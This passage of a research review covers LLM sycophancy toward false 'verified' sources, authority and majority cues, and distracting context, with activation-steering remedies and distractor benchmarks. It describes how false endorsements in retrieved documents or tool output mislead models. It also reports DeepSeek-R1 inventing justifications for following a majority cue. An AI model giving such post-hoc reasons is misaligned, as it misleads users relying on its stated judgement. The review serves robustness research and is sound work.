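| Model | Direction removed | Prompts with the source note | Prompts with the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | -69.6 | -16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | -10.8 | -41.6 |
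| GPT-OSS | Source | -77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | -9.4 | -16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | -64.3 | -37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | -33.8 |

Removing the source direction lowered compliance with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 points, while removing the user direction had much less effect on it. The separation was weaker for the user's claims. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced compliance with those claims at least as much as removing the direction fitted to them. As a control, removing a direction associated with the model's general role as an assistant changed the results in these three models by at most 2.7 points.

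OLMo-2 failed this control because removing the assistant direction lowered its source compliance by 70.1 points, slightly more than the 65.9 points from removing the source direction. Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their claim that the two behaviours have separate causes.

Gemma-4 was a different kind of exception because it often followed wrong sources, but no direction found in the study reliably controlled this. The fitted direction reflected whether the prompt contained an endorsement and how strongly the note was worded, yet removing it lowered wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%.

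In the other models, removing the source direction and removing the user direction had very different effects, which is puzzling because the two directions are almost the same. Their cosine similarity is between 0.90 and 0.995 (1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles). In GPT-OSS it is 0.995, so if an activation pointed exactly along the source direction, removing the user direction would delete 99% of its component along the source direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the directions share a large part that represents an endorsement, and that the small remaining part distinguishes who made it. They didn't test that small part in isolation, so this is still a guess.

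For each medical question, Joswin and colleagues calculated the change in activation caused by the physician's hint. Adding this change to the clean prompt reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, about the same as a random vector.

These findings may be compatible. Joswin and colleagues' questions had four options, and their hints pointed to different letters on different questions. Averaging would cancel the information about which letter to choose, so a model given the average on a clean prompt would have no particular wrong answer to adopt. Kumar and Chopra's trivia prompts listed only two answers, so anything that moved a model away from the right answer would usually produce the wrong one. Adding their averaged direction to clean prompts flipped 16% to 59% of correct answers in four of the five open-weight models.

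### Removal as a remedy

For practical use, Kumar and Chopra fitted a broader authority direction to correct and wrong source notes together, then removed the part that overlapped with the assistant direction. Removing the resulting direction from Qwen3.5 reduced how often it followed a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The rate fell less in the other three models that responded, from 59.9% to 44.0% for GPT-OSS, 83.4% to 64.0% for OLMo-3.1 and 82.8% to 53.3% for OLMo-2. The direction also worked without refitting on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning.

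Some of these apparent corrections still contained the error. In one reply, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a marker followed by 1961, and the scoring program counted the reply as correct. Kumar and Chopra don't say how common such replies were.

The study found no significant loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro or GSM8K, but its samples were too small to rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. Before any removal, four of the five models solved only 12% to 52% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which is implausibly low for models of their size and suggests a problem with the test. The study also didn't check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, an important omission for a remedy that works by reducing deference.

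Mammen and colleagues found a similar effect with a direction fitted to correct answers written in either an expert's or a beginner's style, without endorsements or any mention of who wrote them. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this direction brought accuracy on MedMCQA closer to the clean level. A model may therefore represent expertise similarly whether a title or a writing style conveys it.

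### Comments in program code

A model judging code can trace what the program does, so it has more evidence to go on than it does with trivia. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether programs solved a given task. They used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The judges had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

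The researchers then changed each program in six ways that didn't affect what it did. They added a comment saying that an expert or a beginner had written it, a comment saying "correct code", or comments that misdescribed the task. They also replaced the variable names with random letters or inserted a function that the program never used. The table shows the resulting change in GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

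| Change to the program | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| "An expert wrote this" (authority) | +1.3 points | -2.1 points |
| "A beginner wrote this" (reverse authority) | -5.2 | +6.3 |
| "Correct code" | +6.3 | -11.0 |
| Misdescribed task | -24.5 | +17.2 |
| Random variable names | -0.3 | -4.5 |
| Unused function | -4.3 | +1.0 |

The largest single drop, 26.7 points, occurred when comments misdescribed the task in correct Java programs, which has nothing to do with authority. The expert comment changed GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 4.3 points in any language, although it was strongly worded and often included a guarantee that the code was correct. The words "correct code" alone had more effect. This resembles Hu and Qu's finding that most of the pressure came from the repeated answer and did not require attributing it to a speaker.

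A beginner's comment had a larger effect than an expert's. It lowered accuracy on correct programs by an average of 12.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.3 for GPT-4o-mini, while the expert's comment changed it by less than 2 points for both. However, many of the beginner comments also warned that the code might contain mistakes, so the effect may come from the warning as much as from the programmer's status. The beginner's comment hardly changed GPT-4o's overall accuracy. Without it, GPT-4o judged too many incorrect programs to be correct, so the comment improved its accuracy on incorrect programs by enough to offset the loss on correct ones.

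These judges are all from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may react differently. Moon and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably less affected. For example, comments that misdescribed the task affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini.

### Why trivia answers flip so easily

An expert's comment on a program has much less effect than a verified-source note on a trivia question. The models and wordings differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but one likely reason is that a model can't check a trivia answer by reasoning. It has to recall that a Kentish Glory is a moth, whereas it can check its answer to the printer question by redoing the multiplication.

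The format also made it easier for the models to switch answers. The wrong answer was always plausible because both options came from the same category, and the instruction to reply in one short sentence left no room to weigh it. The models may also have thought they were supposed to use the note. A person who found a slip of paper with the verified answer next to a quiz question might assume they were meant to copy it.

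Many of these flips could also be reasonable. Suppose a model is 92% sure of its answer, roughly GPT-5.4's clean accuracy, and takes "verified" to mean that the source is right 95% of the time. It should then switch, as in the earlier example with two options, because the source is more likely to be right. This argument doesn't cover questions that the model answers correctly every time, such as the colours of a familiar flag, but Kumar and Chopra didn't report how many of the flips were on such questions. It also doesn't explain why Grok-4.20 abandoned almost nine in ten of its correct answers, unless the model is very unsure of facts it usually gets right or treats "verified" as close to a guarantee. Anyone can add that word to a prompt, so it deserves much less trust than that.

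### Answers built on retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The documents are meant to correct the model's memory, which may be outdated or wrong, so the model has to defer to them to some extent. But if a page has wrong closing times for a museum marked "verified", the model may give those times even when it has the right ones in memory.

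Kumar and Chopra tried a simple version of this by moving the false endorsement from a note into a block labelled as a retrieved document.

| Model | Wrong answers with a note | Wrong answers with a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 98.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.1% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.7% | 64.0% |

The models were more sceptical of the document but still gave the wrong answer 41% to 70% of the time. Removing the source direction lowered these rates by 22 to 31 percentage points. The test involved no search, so it doesn't measure how often a real system would retrieve such a document.

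*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different sources and found that they preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals or social media users. Among sources of the same type, they preferred the more popular ones. Ranking sources this way is sensible on average, but someone can exploit it by attributing a false claim to a government.

An official-looking format may matter less than it seems. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item, about which it had no knowledge of its own, and gave it the option to abstain. In a first experiment, the model adopted a false code from a tool's output in 14 of 24 trials, but never when the code appeared in an earlier assistant message. In a repeat four days later, it adopted the code from the tool's output in 7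 of 24 trials and again never from the assistant message.

The earlier difference between the tool's record and the assistant's remark may have arisen because the prompt presented only the tool's record as something to consult, rather than because the model gives tool output special weight. In a third experiment, the user announced two records in advance, one from a tool and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool output contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did.

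A warning label didn't help much either. In the first experiment, Bronder also wrapped the tool's record in extra fields, one of which marked the claim as "unchecked". The model still adopted 15 of 24 false codes, and it accepted only 3 of 12 correct ones, compared with 11 of 12 without the wrapper. In a separate run, the model could check the code with a reliable tool. It used the tool in all 144 trials, including 96 with a false code, and answered correctly every time. This run also changed the instructions, so the checking tool may not fully explain the result.

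For trivia, too, a second source would provide information that rereading the question can't. A test of a system that uses one should therefore vary both who a claim is attributed to and whether it is true, as Kumar and Chopra recommend for agents. It should also count how often the model accepts correct documents and how often it rejects false ones.

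## Effects of irrelevant information

Distractors include retrieved documents that are true but irrelevant to the question, stray numbers in word problems, and empty remarks about one of the answer options. Researchers call the effect of all three "distraction", although they can mislead a model in different ways.

| Distractor | Example | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless remark about one option | An LLM judge reads that "System Star" likes oranges and apples | The judge picks the named option more often |
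| Irrelevant fact or quantity inside a problem | A problem about Jean's lollipops mentions that her sister has 18 | The model uses the fact in its calculation, or makes some other mistake |
| Irrelevant or misleading documents around a question | A physics question comes with an unrelated article or an old chat | The model makes more errors, often without favouring a particular answer |

The remark about fruit comes from Koo and colleagues' test of LLM judges. Because it names an option, it works like a majority cue, although it includes no claim about what most people prefer. Tests on reasoning benchmarks mostly use extra facts or documents, which don't name an option.

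### One problem with and without extra quantities

Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest into bags of 2, so she can fill (30 − 2) / 2 = 14 bags. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) adds three facts to a Bangla version of this problem: a shop is selling 50 more lollipops, Jean's younger sister has 18, and her friend Mimi eats 3 a day. None of these facts changes how many lollipops Jean has, so the answer is still 14.

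Google's Gemma 3 12B excluded Mimi's lollipops as irrelevant but included the sister's and the shop's, and calculated (30 + 18 + 50 − 2) / 2 = 48. Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, excluded the shop's lollipops after some hesitation because they weren't Jean's. It still included the sister's, calculated (30 + 18 − 2) / 2 = 23, and described its answer as a guess.

Both models did the arithmetic correctly but chose the wrong quantities to include, which is the typical mistake with this kind of distractor. A model can also count something that never happened. In another problem, a farmer earns $294 a week from eggs, and a friend thinks about buying three dozen but doesn't. Gemma calculated the $294, then subtracted $6 for the eggs the friend hadn't bought. The three idle minutes in the printer question are a similar distractor.

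### Early tests on arithmetic problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an influential early test. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K and wrote many versions of each, every one with a single irrelevant sentence added. In a problem about fairground tickets, for example, the added sentence might say that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or give someone's shoe size. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers. GSM-IC contains 58,052 versions, of which the experiments used 4,000.

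The models were code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both released by OpenAI in 2022. The table gives results for code-davinci-002 under four prompting methods.

| Prompt | Original problems solved | Versions with an irrelevant sentence solved | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with a chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |
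| Worked example that splits the problem into subproblems | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Worked example that solves the problem with a program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |

The results in the last column look very poor, partly because the measure is so strict. With 40 versions of each problem, a model that solved 99% of versions and made its errors at random would solve every version of only about two thirds of the problems (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The middle column is a better guide to how often one irrelevant sentence causes an error.

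Even the drop from 95% to 72.4% may overstate the effect. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a model might fail the same problems after any change to the text. Comparing types of added sentence avoids this issue because it uses only altered versions. With the chain-of-thought prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of versions with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an on-topic one. Mentioning someone connected with a character in the problem also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 68.3%. The size of the irrelevant number mattered less. The model solved 70.2% of versions when that number was close to the others in the problem and 74.6% when it wasn't.

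Mirzadeh and colleagues made the distractors harder to dismiss in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Their irrelevant-clause test adds clauses, called NoOps, that read like part of the problem but require no operation. In the printer question, a NoOp could be "three of the pages came out slightly faint." Faint pages still count, so the answer remains 108, but a model that treats every number as relevant may subtract three and answer 105.

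Such a clause could lower accuracy through its meaning, its extra number or its added length. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these explanations with a filler clause that contains the same number but suggests no calculation. In the printer example, this might be "The printer has a large 3 painted on its side." If a model subtracts three after reading about faint pages but not after reading about the painted number, the cause is how it interpreted the clause. Length alone seems to do little harm. Accuracy on problems padded with filler text differed from accuracy on the originals by 0.4 percentage points for direct answers and 1.6 with a chain of thought.

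Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of the required steps, so they knew exactly where each distractor entered. Irrelevant context affected both the path models took through a problem and the accuracy of their arithmetic.

GSM-IC is now too easy for many models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found that reasoning models remained highly accurate on it even when they reasoned at length. A good score on GSM-IC is therefore weak evidence that a model can ignore harder distractors.

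### Larger losses on Bangla problems

The lollipop problem belongs to DistractMath-BN, which Al Nazi and colleagues built from two sets of Bangla word problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. They wrote up to three versions of each problem, one for each type of distractor. The altered problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, so the test is harder than GSM-IC, which adds a single sentence. After GPT-4.1 and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers hadn't changed, 3,685 altered problems remained.

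| Type of distractor | Example | Error rates across groups of models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity belonging to a related person or thing | Jean's sister has 18 lollipops | 46% to 94% |
| Another property of the same thing | A man who walks 20 miles a day takes 1.5 hours over it | 24% to 81% |
| Event with no effect on the result | A friend considers buying eggs but doesn't | 27% to 86% |

Quantities about related people or things harmed performance the most. This agrees with results on GSM-IC, where sentences on the problem's topic were harder to ignore than off-topic ones, such as a sentence giving a stranger's shoe size.

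The next table gives accuracy before and after the researchers added distractors. The two Qwen 3 models are reasoning models. The others wrote an ordinary chain of thought after reading five worked examples.

| Model | MGSM | MGSM with distractors | MSVAMP | MSVAMP with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 35.8% |
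| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 22.2% | 54.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8% | 26.3% | 60.7% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 82.8% | 62.9% | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% |

The ordinary models lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9. The smallest drop was 3.2 points, for Qwen 2.5 7B on MGSM, but that model solved barely a quarter of the original problems, so its small drop doesn't show robustness. Gemma 3 12B lost 22.5 and 23.6 points, not much more than the reasoning models.

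The reasoning models also wrote more, roughly 3,100 tokens per problem compared with about 600. Distractors made their responses longer still. On MGSM, Qwen 3 8B's average rose from 2,074 tokens to 3,662. Al Nazi and colleagues stopped these models after 7,168 tokens, so some of their errors may be unfinished answers.

One published example of such a failure probably has little to do with distraction. In the problem, a man called Pancho walks 20 miles a day and, "except for weekends", 10 miles. The answer key gives 120 miles a week, which assumes that he walks 20 miles on weekdays and 10 on weekend days, although the wording suggests the reverse. Al Nazi and colleagues blame both the problem's structure and the added walking times for Qwen 3 8B's failure to answer. But in the published excerpts, the model's chain of thought keeps returning to the contradiction between the two distances, which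 were already in the original problem. Gemma 3 12B didn't use the walking times either, and got the problem wrong because it counted only one weekend day.

Another Bangla test, *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025), included a much larger model but far fewer problems. It added one to four distractors to 60 school problems. Accuracy fell by about 20% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 once there were two distractors. One problem asks how many toy cars two boys have. If the second boy gives the first two cars, they have the same number. If the first gives the second two cars instead, the second has twice as many as the first. Gemini correctly answered 10 and 14. When the researchers added the true but unnecessary fact that there were fewer than 25 cars in total, it answered 6 and 10. That answer satisfies the new condition but breaks one of the original ones, since the second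 exchange would leave the boys with 4 and 12 cars.

Both models were about 6.5% more accurate when Prama and colleagues translated the original problems into English. Neither Bangla study also ran its distractor test in English, so some of the large losses in accuracy may come from the models' difficulty with Bangla. These losses shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of distractors on English problems.

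### Documents and chats around the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) places distractors around the question rather than inside it. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 existing datasets and has 2,766 questions in each of four conditions. In the clean condition, a model received only the normal task. In the other three, it also received random documents, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but does not help answer it. Some datasets already included hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest.

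The table gives scores for three of the seven models on the reasoning datasets, which have answer keys. BBEH-Mini contains difficult reasoning puzzles, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
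| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA-Diamond | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | BBEH-Mini | 55.3 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | BBEH-Mini | 33.5 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
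| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |

Every distractor lowered every score in this table, but the pattern differs a lot between models. Hard negatives halved Gemini's score on the puzzles and hardly affected its mathematics score, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points on mathematics. Qwen did worst on the science questions when the documents were random. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Gemini's losses there amount to one or two problems.

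For these scores, Lee and colleagues mostly used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, with *k* = 8 where the original benchmark didn't set a value. This can hide most of a distractor's effect. If a distractor lowers a model's accuracy on a question from 60% to 30% per attempt, pass@8 falls only from 99.9% (1 − 0.4⁸) to 94.2% (1 − 0.7⁸), although a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 70% of the time instead of 40%.

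The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", overstates the loss. It is the relative fall in one small model's average over all 11 datasets, from 32.4 to 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That average is a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. Most of the drop comes from one score, for customer-service tasks in retail, which fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean, the same 11 scores fall from about 48 to 27, which is still a large loss of 45%.

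Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone can make models misaligned, citing large drops on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. But the scores they quote, 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, appear in their table under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, compared with 94.0 and 93.0 on clean prompts.

Across the datasets, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer responses, which suggests that the models spent the extra reasoning on text that looked relevant. However, the comparison pooled random documents, chats and hard negatives, and the most similar texts were probably mostly hard negatives, which differ from the other distractors in ways besides similarity.

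Related text can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish" and similar words. In the same paper, irrelevant or random context slightly lowered the score of the correct word in all the tested models except an instruction-tuned one. Researchers therefore have to check that a distractor neither contains the answer nor hints at what kind of answer to give.

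### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Gema and colleagues used questions so simple that any error is surprising. In one set, each prompt begins with "You have an apple and an orange", followed by one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Another set uses snippets of Python code as distractors.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled condition, they gave models a reasoning budget ranging from zero to thousands of tokens. In the natural condition, they set no budget, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

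Claude Opus 4 got almost every fruit question right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It fell to about 80% when the distractor was Python code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the fruit questions. DeepSeek-R1 declined most steeply in the natural condition, where its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest.

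DeepSeek-R1's decline is weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, and then the longest of five responses will be the worst even if the length did no harm. The controlled condition avoids this problem because the researchers set the reasoning budget, and DeepSeek-R1 did not decline there. Claude Opus 4 declined in both conditions, which is stronger evidence that extra reasoning harmed it.

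The models' chains of thought suggest how this happened. The models began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible for exam questions because they rarely include unnecessary information.

Some errors occurred because a question resembled a familiar puzzle. One question describes a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models treated the question as the birthday paradox and started calculating probabilities. In the controlled condition, adding more distractors improved accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the question look less like the paradox. Distractors can therefore remove one source of error while adding another.

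In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from details such as sleep, stress and hours of study. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

### Does attention to a distractor cause the error?

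Lee and colleagues gave Gema's fruit questions to Qwen3-4B-Thinking and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model put far more strong attention on the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. They conclude that when models make mistakes, they often rely on misleading text.

Attention must play some part, because it is the only way a sentence in the prompt can influence later tokens in this type of model. It is still unclear whether more attention to the distractor causes more errors, and comparing right and wrong answers can't establish this. Once a model starts calculating with the irrelevant probabilities, it will keep attending to them to retrieve the numbers, so the attention may be a result of the mistake. Some distractors may also be more confusing than others, which could increase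 both attention and errors. A model also has to read a sentence to reject it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

A better comparison would sample many answers to the same prompt and measure attention only up to the first wrong step. This would rule out explanations based on differences between distractors or on attention that follows a mistake. The result would still be a correlation in one small model on one artificial task.

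An experiment would have to change the model's attention to the distractor directly. Raising or lowering that attention by degrees would be more informative than blocking it entirely, which would prove little because it is almost the same as deleting the sentence. The experiment would then do the same with a harmless filler sentence. If errors come from attention being drawn away from the relevant text, more attention to the filler should cause them too. If only the distractor causes errors, they come from the information the model takes from it.

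For now, the clean comparisons support a simpler claim, that adding distractors causes errors. The attention results are a plausible lead about the mechanism.

### Bias towards an answer or general loss of accuracy

A distractor biases a model towards an answer if the model's errors cluster on an answer that the distractor predicts. If the errors scatter, the distractor has only made the model less accurate. One distracting sentence can have both effects. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. GSM-IC adds the irrelevant fact that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With three different prompts, code-davinci-002 answered $96, $960 and $192. Only the $960 answer used the irrelevant ten. The other two came from counting one bar a month ($8 × 12) and two bars a month ($8 × 24).

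Accuracy alone doesn't show whether distractors bias a model towards a particular wrong answer or make it less accurate in general. To distinguish the two, a researcher can calculate in advance the wrong answer each distractor is expected to produce, then count how often the model gives it. Suppose a model gets 20 of 200 original problems wrong, and gives the predicted wrong answer on one of them. With distractors added, it gets 50 wrong, and 35 of those match the prediction. Errors rise by 30 and predicted answers by 34, so bias towards the predicted answer could account for the whole drop in accuracy. If only 5 of the 50 had matched, most of the drop would be a general loss of accuracy.

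Changing the irrelevant number provides a second check. If Jean's sister has 24 lollipops instead of 18, a model that adds them to Jean's will answer 26 instead of 23. If a model's wrong answer doesn't change with the number, the model is making some other mistake. Multiple-choice questions should include the predicted wrong answer and other wrong options that are equally plausible but unrelated to the distractor.

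By this standard, quantities inside a problem often bias the answer. The lollipop, egg and $960 errors all come from using a particular irrelevant fact, and Shi and colleagues describe using the irrelevant number as a common type of error. But examples don't show what share of the errors are of this kind.

The effects of random documents and chats look more like a general loss of performance, since these texts suggest no particular answer. Lee and colleagues also found that the models' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, up to ten. In Mammen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a physician's wrong answer lowered a model's entropy. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because Mammen and colleagues measured uncertainty about the answer options, while Lee and colleagues measured it over the words of a whole response. Still, entropy should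 fall when a model settles on a wrong answer and rise when it is confused.

Hard negatives can belong to either group. Lee and colleagues describe the hard negatives for GPQA-Diamond as "conflicting". A document that contradicts the facts needed for a question may support a specific wrong option. It then works much like a wrong cue from a source, so the test should record which option the model chose as well as whether it was right.

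## Effects on preference judgements and on factual questions

Most of the studies described so far tested one kind of cue on their own choice of models and questions, which makes it hard to compare the effects of a majority opinion, an expert's opinion and an irrelevant remark. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all three on the same five models and compared the results on preference pairs with those on exam questions.

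The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b (a reasoning version of Llama 3.3). All five were current in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The preference pairs came from four datasets. Emerton-DPO covers mixed tasks, Orca-DPO has academic queries, Py-DPO has Python programs, and Truthy-DPO has responses that differ in factual accuracy. The exam questions came from four MMLU-Pro subjects and had ten options each. Each set had 100 items, and the researchers averaged three runs at temperature 0.7.

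The majority and authority cues always supported a wrong answer. The distractor was a remark such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend", which named the correct answer in one version of the test and a wrong answer in the other. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the five models, in percentage points.

| Question set | Majority cue | Authority cue | Distractor naming the correct answer | Distractor naming a wrong answer |
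|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | -38 | +8 | -18 | +9 |
| Orca-DPO | -26 | +2 | -9 | +5 |
| Py-DPO | -19 | -1 | -7 | +2 |
| Truthy-DPO | -17 | -1 | -6 | +4 |
| **Preference average** | **-25** | **+2** | **-10** | **+5** |
| Mathematics | -4 | -14 | -1 | +1 |
| Chemistry | 0 | -16 | +1 | -2 |
| History | -2 | -17 | -3 | -2 |
| Psychology | -2 | -11 | -3 | 0 |
| **Exam average** | **-2** | **-15** | **-2** | **-1** |

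These models appeared to be influenced by majority opinion on preference questions and by expert opinion on factual questions. However, the two kinds of question also differed in the wording of the authority cue and the number of options, and either difference could have produced part of the pattern.

### Majority claims

Every model lost accuracy on every preference dataset when the majority favoured the wrong response. GPT-4o lost an average of 7 points and Llama 3.3 lost 37, with the two reasoning models in between.

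Answers changed about as often on exam questions (25%) as on preference pairs (28%). Nearly all the changes on preference pairs went from right to wrong, while those on exam questions went in all directions and mostly cancelled out, as sampling noise would. GPT-4o changed about 60% of its chemistry answers whether the added text was a majority claim, an authority claim or a remark about hiking, so those answers were probably unstable even without the added text.

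A majority's opinion is also better evidence about a preference than about a fact. In one published example, a user asks for the best restaurant nearby, and both responses explain that the model doesn't know the location. The prompt then says that 90% of people believe option A is better and asks which is better. If the right answer is whichever response people preferred, this cue misstates the right answer. The majority cue also did less damage where a model could check something, such as a program in Py-DPO or a factual claim in Truthy-DPO, than on the mixed tasks of Emerton-DPO. That fits the explanation, though four datasets are too few to establish it.

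The models were also probably guessing more often on the pairs than on the exam questions. They got 71% of the pairs right on clean prompts, but about 40% of those right answers were lucky guesses, by the same estimate as for the small models in the line comparison. On the exam questions, which had ten options, they got 65% right, and only about 6% of those right answers would have been lucky guesses.

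In another published case, DeepSeek-R1 compared two short answers about what a character called Corelli has a passion for. In its chain of thought, R1 wrote that both contained the same facts, then that 90% of people preferred A, and then found reasons why A was better. Wang and colleagues call this an illusion of independent judgement. The reasons R1 gave would mislead anyone who relied on them, even though following the majority seems a sensible way to break a tie.

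### Why authority had the opposite pattern

The authority cue lowered accuracy in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and exam subject, but raised it slightly on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because an expert citation leads a model to check a response more thoroughly. They suggest that models defer to experts on exam questions because the content is technical and the models lack confidence in their own answers.

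The rise in accuracy on preference pairs may be due to chance. Accuracy went up in 11 of the 20 combinations and down in 8, and more than two thirds of the total gain came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on Emerton-DPO. GPT-4o's accuracy there rose from 66% to 80%, but its clean accuracy on the same dataset was between 76% and 80% in the study's other tests, so the rise may have been a return to its usual level that coincided with the cue. If extra checking had caused the gain, accuracy on exam questions should have risen too, since they give a model more to check.

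Lack of confidence is a more plausible explanation for the losses on exam questions than technical content, since history had the largest average loss. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points in mathematics, where it scored 94% on clean prompts, and 17 in history, where it scored 69%. However, it also lost 13 points in chemistry, where it scored 91% on clean prompts.

A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of question used different cues. The published preference example asks which song the Rolling Stones were playing when Meredith Hunter was stabbed at the Altamont concert in 1969. The response marked as worse is "Under My Thumb", followed by a made-up reference to a book called *Principles of Information Verification*. The better response names the same song and adds some background. The worse response is therefore true, and the reference contains no claim that it is the better of the two.

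The cue in the published exam example is much more direct. The question, about the long-term effects of the emancipation of the Russian serfs, includes a statement that Professor Johnson, a renowned history expert at Harvard, says the answer is a decline in agriculture. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included evidence against this option and hesitation about contradicting the professor, but the model chose it anyway. If these two examples are typical, the study compared a weak cue on preference pairs with a strong one on exam questions.

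Both cues fit common definitions of authority bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a benchmark built from human preference pairs, defines it as a tendency to prefer answers that include citations or references. The catalogue in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines it as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures. A model could have one tendency without the other.

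Citations can also have more effect than they did here. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed both LLM and human judges. A more believable reference might have done more harm here, because the one used was a book about verifying information, an unlikely source for the events at a rock concert.

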